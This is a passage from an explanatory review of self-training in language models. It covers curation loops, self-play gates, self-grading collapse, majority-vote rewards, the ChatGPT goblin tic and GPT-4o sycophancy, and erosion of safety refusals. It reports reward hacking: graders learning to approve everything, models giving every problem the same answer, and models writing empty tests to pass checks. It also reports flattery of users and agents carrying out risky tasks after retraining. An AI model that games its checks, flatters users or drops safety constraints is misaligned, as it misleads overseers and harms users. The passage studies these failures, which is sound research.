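The outcome also depends on who curates. Ferbach and colleagues cite an image-rating dataset whose documentation warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested curators who deliberately choose badly and found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

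### Curation when models train on each other

With one model, more curation moves the output toward what the curators like. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models learn from each other's output. In their example, a text model writes captions for an image model's pictures, and the image model draws pictures from those captions. Curators push the text model in a direction that improves it by their own measure, but at the point where neither model would change further, more curation makes the text model worse by that measure.

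The numbers in this example have a problem. With the update rule in the paper, the two models would never reach that point, because part of any deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models. But the reversal can also happen in a pair that does settle down. Suppose x is the quality that curators want in captions and y is the amount of detail, both measured from their starting levels. Curators' picks add 1 to x and, as a side effect, take 1 from y. Learning from the other model's output also changes both:

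new x = −0.8x + 0.4y + 1

new y = 0.4x + 0.8y − 1

The first round raises x from 0 to 1, but after many rounds x settles at −1 and y at −7. Most of the lost detail carries over from one round to the next, so the loss builds up and eventually lowers x by more than the curators raise it. Someone who checked the captions only after the first round would conclude that curation was working.

One model's curators can also affect the other model. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with strongly linked models, slightly more curation of the first model improved it but made the second worse by the standards of the second model's users. The researchers also tested pairs of image generators, where one set of curators preferred warm colors and the other preferred cool ones, and pairs of small language models that summarized and paraphrased text. They report that more curation did not always bring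 a model closer to its users' preferences in these experiments either.

Zhang and colleagues proved that two such models stabilize if each training set contains enough real data. Their final preference scores then differ from those of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the synthetic share. Real data therefore limits both the damage and the benefit that curation can bring.

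## Models that set or grade their own exercises

In most of the filtering experiments, people supplied the questions and the checker was separate from the model. Developers can also let a model write its own exercises, grade its own answers, or do both. This saves human labor and may be the only option for problems that nobody can solve yet. However, it removes some of the outside checking.

### Self-play with Python programs

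In self-play, one role (the proposer) writes tasks and another (the solver) attempts them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems such as Absolute Zero, which starts without any human-written tasks. (A later section covers what this training did to its safety.) To find out what keeps such a loop stable, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, in both roles. A training step goes as follows:

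1. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program to get the real output.
3. A gate decides whether the task enters the training pool. The strict gate runs the program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters.
4. The solver predicts the output of a task from the pool 16 times.
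5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

A grounded solver gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. An ungrounded solver's reward is the share of the 16 predictions that agree with its own. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so harder tasks give it a higher reward. For a grounded proposer, the success rate is the share of predictions that match the real output. For an ungrounded proposer, it is the share that match the output the proposer said its program would have.

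The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model was correct about 14 percent of the time in Python and 53 percent in the small language.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | Strict | 71% | 61% |
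| Grounded | Ungrounded | Strict | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Strict | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the strict gate, the model improved even when neither reward used the real output. With the gate off, all four Python runs fell to almost zero. Training with ungrounded rewards was stable behind a strict gate (second and third rows), contrary to the summary in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which says the study found collapse when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails.

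### How agreement replaces accuracy

Suppose 10 of the solver's 16 predictions are "12" and 6 are "15". An ungrounded solver gets a reward of 10/16 = 0.625 for each "12" and 6/16 = 0.375 for each "15", so training makes "12" more likely whether or not it is right. Once all 16 predictions agree, each gets the maximum reward of 1, so no prediction beats the group average and the solver stops learning.

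In the ungated Python runs with ungrounded solvers, the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

Grounded solvers failed instead because, with the gate off, the pool filled with programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, Python doesn't always print the items of a set in the same order. A real output from one run may then be wrong for the next. The small language rules out such programs, and grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy there without a gate. So a loop with a grounded solver needs tasks with one definite answer, which either a gate or the language itself can guarantee.

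Pu and colleagues also report that, with the gate off and an ungrounded solver, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded, which they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which makes it easier for the solver's answers to agree. The rewards don't prevent this collapse. If the solver always gives the same wrong answer, it earns 1 because its answers agree, and the grounded proposer earns 1 because they are all wrong.

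But the evidence that grounding the proposer makes matters worse is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox is only about how fast they collapsed, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy, 38 percent against 18. The paper also argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that clean tasks speed up the collapse. The results do show that real information in the proposer's reward doesn't protect an ungrounded solver.

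### Loosening the gate

With both roles ungrounded, the researchers then made the gate leak, so that it admitted a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. A 5 percent leak raised the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test tasks of the same kind fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was 65.1 percent with a 20 percent leak and 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak.

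A leak of 40 percent wiped out nearly all of the improvement in a broader test average, which included other kinds of tasks. The average reached 61.9 percent with the strict gate but only 32.9 percent with the 40 percent leak, slightly above its value before training. It fell below that starting value only with a leak of 70 percent, so a developer who compared the model only with its starting point would miss the loss at 40 percent.

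The training gap gives the earliest warning, but calculating it requires the real outputs. A developer who has only the agreement reward gets no warning, because that reward goes up.

Even with a small leak, bad tasks can also make up a large share of the pool. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid and the gate admits 5 percent of those, about 5 percent of the pool is invalid. If the proposer deteriorates until 90 percent are invalid, the same gate lets the invalid share of the pool rise to 31 percent. This kind of feedback may explain why the loop collapsed at a leak of 40 percent, although a theory of noisy graders with fixed tasks predicts that learning continues at any leak below 100 percent.

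In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 percent. The model did about as well as the strictly gated one until step 400, but at step 500 its accuracy was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the strictly gated model. Pu and colleagues conclude that loosening the gate hurts even after training has stabilized. However, the run with the same leak from the start did far better, so chance differences between runs may account for much of the drop.

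Even with the strict gate, learning stalled late in training, when less than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead uses a small set of outside tasks as a reference and rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver in a similar direction. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this reward beat a reward for difficulty by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics.

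### A grader that learns to say yes

Checking whether an answer follows a complicated request is harder for a computer than running a Python program. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turned each request into a checklist. For example, an answer might need exactly three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A language model graded each item yes or no, and the reward was based on the share of items that passed. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B this way and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that simple rules can check.

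| Grader during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Fixed rules | 500 | 88.9% |
| A separate, larger model | 500 | 85.0% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, changing as it trained | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with the remedy below | 100 | 77.0% |

When the model graded itself without safeguards, its score fell by about 19 points. The researchers call this always-yes collapse, because the grader comes to approve nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it. They give two causes. First, the grader misses the same errors as the writer, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the answers the model most readily writes. Second, the same parameters control both writing and grading, so training can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient.

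A model that grades its own answers can easily gain more reward by grading leniently than by answering better. Suppose 60 percent of its answers are good, and the grader approves 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. If each approved answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Raising the share of good answers to 80 percent would increase the average to 0.78. Approving every answer would increase it to 1, even if the share of good answers stayed at 60 percent.

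The frozen copy helps separate the two causes. It had the starting model's blind spots but couldn't become more lenient, and the model graded by it neither improved nor got worse. The large drop appeared only when the grader could change during training, although that run was also twice as long.

The remedy also trains the model as a grader. The model practices on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers where its repeated votes strongly agreed. A penalty discourages yes votes on answers that failed at least one checklist item. With known labels and the penalty, the score reached 75.6 percent. Adding the model's recent answers raised it to 76.3 percent, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0 percent. An independent checker still produced a much larger gain. The known labels come from outside the model, so the remedy restores part of the outside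 signal that self-grading had removed. The repaired runs lasted only 100 steps, too short to show that the remedy prevents the collapse seen by step 400.

Another way to anchor a grader is to give it the right answer during training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) did this through self-distillation, with a reference solution as the hint. They then used the trained grader to critique an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts over up to 20 rounds of revision. When they used an untrained grader instead, the scores it gave rose from round to round while the model's accuracy stalled. On hard science problems, the model solved 11.4 percent with the untrained grader and 42.4 percent with the trained one.

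They also trained the answering model with this feedback, but still based the reward on the true final answer. Its success rate on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the first attempt, before any feedback. Training with feedback from an untrained self-grader improved first attempts almost as much. A poor grader seems to do much less harm when it only provides feedback and the true answers determine the reward.

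### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting lets a model train without a grader. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that ended in the most common answer. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, its accuracy peaked at about double that of the starting model. With two of the sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers.

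On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The reward for agreement rose sharply as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning stayed intact. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0.

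The decline can start before the model finds this shortcut. Suppose four of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, one is right and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the four and wrongly rejects the right one, but it correctly rejects the other 11, so 69 percent of the rewards are accurate. If all 16 attempts later agree on the wrong answer, none of the rewards are accurate. This explains a pattern that Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. In their experiment, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent, while the majority answer stayed right about 70 percent of the time.

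*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that training on majority votes concentrates the model on whichever answer was most common at the start, as long as that answer stays the most common. Suppose 40 percent of attempts give the same wrong answer and 35 percent give the right one. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, then after five rounds 96 percent of attempts give the wrong answer and less than 3 percent give the right one.

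But the theorem alone predicts a plateau, not a collapse. If the model kept its original majority answers, it would end up as accurate as a majority vote of the starting model, which is usually better than a single attempt. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, the majority answers must change from right to wrong. The theorem assumes they don't change, but they do when the model takes the shortcut of giving every problem the same answer.

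He and colleagues tested majority votes and four rewards based on the model's confidence. In nearly all settings, performance rose and then fell. One reward led to very short answers, and two others led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on only 32 or 128 problems, however, stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With a few problems, the model can settle on a separate answer to each one, after which it has little left to learn. A large set keeps supplying new problems, and giving them all the same answer becomes an easier way for the model to make its answers agree.

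These results suggest that a strict gate alone may not prevent collapse. A gate that checks whether problems have definite answers would have admitted the mathematics problems, yet training on majority votes still collapsed. The gated self-play runs may have avoided collapse partly because they lasted at most 700 steps and gained few new tasks late in training.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Another was to take the majority answers from the starting model and keep them fixed as the training targets. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

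Pan and colleagues instead trained the model to check the answers it chose by majority vote. It learned to call the majority answer correct and the rarest answer incorrect. The researchers dropped a problem from training if the model rejected most of the majority-answer solutions it checked. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose during training from about 22 to nearly 50 percent, while it discarded only about 5 percent of right ones. When three models were given a chance to correct themselves, their average scores were 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with majority votes alone. The method works only if reasoning through a solution reveals errors that counting answers misses. When the researchers tried another training method without balancing positive and negative examples, the checker rejected everything and accuracy fell to nearly zero, the opposite of the collapse in which a checker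 accepts everything.

The model still has no outside information about which answers are right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about a related safeguard that activates when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. Self-checking is safer when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions. The accuracy of its rewards dropped around step 200 but then recovered, while its actual success rate kept rising. Checking the arithmetic in a proposed solution takes little skill, so the model could grade itself fairly well.

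### When the score falls under a real grader

A sound grader doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. A program ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. In one 200-step run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent within about 50 steps but was near zero by the end.

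The main experiments chained ten 20-step stretches, with three to five runs for most settings. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34 percent at its best step in a stretch and 17 percent at the last step. After all ten stretches, it scored 11.8 percent and the smaller model scored 4.9 percent. Basing the length of each stretch on when the previous one peaked, and continuing from the best checkpoint, raised the larger model's final score to 22.2 percent. A training method that compares each attempt with its group's average reached 20.7 percent, but the drop within each stretch was about as large. In separate tests with 50-step stretches, KL penalties for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent the drops in score.

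Lin attributes the decline to over-optimization, in which the model narrows to brittle habits that earned rewards early on. But the score that fell was the reward the model was trained to increase, which points to an unstable training method more than to a flawed target. When majority voting fails, by contrast, the reward rises while accuracy falls, because the model is being trained toward the wrong goal.

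The effect may also be smaller than it appears. The best of 20 noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one even if the model never changes. If each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 9 points, the expected gap would be about 17 points, which is what Lin found. In the tests with 50-step stretches, a model ended one stretch at 6 percent and began the next at 63 percent, apparently from the same checkpoint. Lin also continued training from the peak and from a collapsed checkpoint of the 200-step run. The run from the peak ended at 81 percent and the other at 0 percent, but their averages over all steps were 27 and 24 percent. Scores evidently vary a great deal from step to step, so a single final score is a poor measure of lasting damage.

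Lin limits the claim to this setting, which used one main model family, one type of task and mainly one simple form of reinforcement learning. A single short run with a Gemma model showed a similar rise and fall. But in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training on true answers kept improving the model well past the point where training on majority votes failed, so a decline under a sound reward isn't inevitable.

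A developer with even a small set of reliably graded problems can tell the two failures apart by plotting the training reward alongside the success rate on those problems. If the reward rises while the success rate falls, the model needs better information about which answers are right. If both fall, the reward may be fine, and a more stable training method or an earlier checkpoint is the better fix to try first.

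## Goblins and flattery in ChatGPT

A chatbot's tone can't be checked against a correct answer the way a program can be checked with tests. OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards for style or popularity changed ChatGPT in ways the company didn't want. In one, its models began mentioning goblins habitually. In the other, an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

### A reward for nerdiness

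In November 2025, after the launch of the model GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in a check of verbal tics. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 percent. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

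The habit got stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time employees found out where it was concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, called Nerdy, had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. We can use these shares to compare the rates per response:

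(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all the others.

The prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it. Employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare the model's different answers to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without either word.

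OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but even a small scoring bias compounds over many rounds, as with the biased grader in an earlier section. The audit may also have picked up a preference for playfulness rather than for the word "goblin", since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout. Rescoring the same answers with only the goblins removed would settle this. The effect on the model is similar either way, because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the goblin.

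### How far the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked samples during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Equal proportional increases can still be very different in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 1 to 10 percent of answers with the prompt and a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent without it are both tenfold.

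The increase in real conversations was much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives these changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Decrease |

Mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy but less than twofold under the default personality. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because one tracks samples during training and the other compares two released models whose users chose their own topics. Even so, the habit seems to have spread most to personalities with a similar tone.

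In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the problem with two small open models. They generated thousands of answers to ordinary questions, kept those that mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned the models on them under different system prompts, including the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under others.

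| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

By itself, training under a persona prompt barely changed the rate under other prompts. After goblin training without a system prompt, the same persona training raised that rate by about 22 percentage points.

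Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training that changes this default would spread widely, while training that changes only a distant persona would stay local. As evidence, they found that the further a prompt shifted a model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt, the less the trained behavior tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

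The order of training may therefore matter for the goblins. If developers put goblin-filled answers into a model's general fine-tuning data, the effects of later Nerdy training could spread much further than they otherwise would. The experiment is only a rough copy of OpenAI's training, though, because it used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained goblins.

### Reused text or reinforcement learning alone

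OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

OpenAI has measurements for the first three steps, from the audit of the reward and the rising rates in training samples. For the fourth step, it searched the fine-tuning data of the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples it found, or how many came from Nerdy rollouts.

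The fifth step is an inference. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI describes no comparison model trained without the creature examples. It appropriately writes with caution that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training, and that later training "can" spread a tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs.

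Reinforcement learning can probably spread a habit beyond the prompt used in training, even if the model's answers are never reused as fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader that accepted any answer whose own test function ran without an error. Without such reuse, the model learned to write an empty test instead of a correct solution. It did so in 49.8 percent of answers under the training prompt, 41.8 percent without a system prompt and 53.6 percent under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat. However, the training prompt described an expert programmer, which may be closer to a model's default persona than a whimsical mentor is.

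We therefore can't say how much of the goblin habit came from reused text and how much from reinforcement learning alone. Their effects may not simply add together. In the goblin experiment, the two kinds of training produced rates of 46.4 and 0.4 percent under other prompts when used separately, but 68.0 percent when combined. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train four versions of a model, with and without the faulty reward and with and without the creature examples.

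### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it removed the setting where goblins were most common but did not change the model's training. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words, which addresses both possible causes. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after these changes.

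The changes to the reward and the data came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention the listed creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that runs Codex without this instruction. The instruction leaves the root cause in place in GPT-5.5, as PC Gamer objects, but the objection overlooks the changes to the reward and the data.

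A word filter can also miss part of a habit. The model could continue the metaphors with creatures that aren't on the list, and the owl experiments in the first section suggest that a preference can survive in data that never mentions it. A strict filter would also remove sensible answers about pigeons. A LessWrong post, *The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), argues that people noticed this habit only because it showed up as one searchable noun. A reward could also change a model's formatting, its use of tools or how it frames ambiguous questions. The post concludes that such hidden effects are probably much more common, which is plausible, but it has no data on their frequency.

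Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require naming the habit. During goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers without a system prompt close to the original model's. In the smaller model, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high. Mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt reduced the rate under other prompts to 4.0 percent. So a model's own text can also limit the spread of a habit, provided that the developer saved the text before the habit appeared. If GPT-5.4 had been the reference, both methods would have tended to preserve the goblins already in its answers.

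### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The flattery came a year earlier, with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please or agree with the user. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

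OpenAI updated the model by fine-tuning it on good answers written by people or existing models, then using reinforcement learning with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned these clicks into scores for new answers.

The update also included changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

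A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. With only one new signal, at 20 percent of the total weight, the honest answer still leads:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08

With both new signals at 20 percent each, the flattering answer wins:

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

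A developer who tested the two signals separately would have approved both.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

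### Why the tests passed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy specifically, even though its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

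OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But these measurements had nearly the same weakness as the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, just as the self-graded models in the previous section earned higher rewards while their answers got worse.

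The remaining check was the judgment of people who talked to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers found its behavior slightly off, but that its internal testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, the company launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the user data looked good.

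### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and to change its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, the kind of feature that later included Nerdy.

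In the second account, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treating problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored a version from March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe as sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. But by October, OpenAI had set a goal in an internal memo of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, so it still had a reason to favor answers that bring people back.

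The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, and the cases alone can't show how much the chatbot's flattery contributed to the crises.

### Flattery before user feedback

User feedback is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The first benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user pushed back. The second measured agreement with users' stated opinions, and the third flattery and evasion in personal advice.

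In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, changed more in the next stage, reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, although that stage was meant to improve correctness.

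The study didn't include GPT-4o or feedback from a live chatbot, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have amplified an existing tendency to flatter. Because OpenAI also fine-tunes on answers written by existing models, flattery could pass from one model to the next as the goblins did. OpenAI hasn't reported whether this happened.

### Approval instead of benefit

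The goblin habit began with a faulty score, and the model's own text may then have carried it into later training. GPT-4o's new feedback came from real people, so its rollouts were grounded, like the padlock games. Training on these rollouts can correct a model's beliefs about which answers people like, but nobody had recorded whether the answers helped people.

One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Someone who asked the same question seriously might well click thumbs-up. If the cafe lost money months later, that loss would never reach the training data. The preference filters described earlier have the same limitation, since they record what people pick, not what happens to them afterwards.

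Collecting more clicks would only measure approval more precisely. Long-term satisfaction is probably a closer measure of benefit, but a person can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time. OpenAI could reduce the goblins by correcting a reward and cleaning its data, but flattery calls for a different measurement. Yang and colleagues used one such measurement, a pushback benchmark that counts how often a model gives up a correct answer to please the user. It works only when someone already knows the correct answer, which is rarely the case for the personal advice many people now seek from ChatGPT.

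## Safety training that erodes during self-training

A model can't earn a reward computed by running code through flattery, so this kind of reward avoids the problem that user clicks caused in ChatGPT, but it covers only what the code checks. In several experiments since 2025, models got better at checkable tasks while refusing fewer dangerous requests. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call this safety-property erosion, in which successive updates improve task performance but weaken a previously reliable constraint. They distinguish it from model collapse and catastrophic forgetting because a model can lose variety or old skills without breaking a safety rule.

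### Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested three systems that retrain a model. The first was Absolute Zero, the self-play system mentioned earlier, in which one model writes and solves coding tasks. They compared four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models those were trained from.

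The table shows percentages before and after self-training. For HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, which are collections of harmful requests, it shows the share of answers that a grader judged safe. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the share of requests for malicious code that the model clearly refused. The last column shows accuracy on a mathematics test.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen | Mathematics |
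|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested | 66.2 → 76.2 |
| 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
| 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the smaller drops could individually be due to chance. For example, the 7B Base model's drop in the first column is 18 answers out of 400. But all four models lost about 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The largest drop was in malicious code, where the 7B Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

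Shao and colleagues also ran the self-training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate declined gradually.

The second system, AgentGen, trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on planning tasks set in environments invented by a language model. Its safe rate also fell in 2,000 tests of agent behavior. The third, SEAgent, operates a computer by looking at the screen, and a second program gives it harder exercises as it improves. After training, its success rate in a code editor rose from 13.0 to 40.5 percent, but the share of risky tasks it carried out also rose, from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. For example, the original agent refused to put a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, but the retrained one went ahead. Unsafe behavior rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent with phishing websites and fell from 44.4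 to 12.5 percent with CAPTCHAs, though results for single categories are noisy because only 140 tests cover ten categories.

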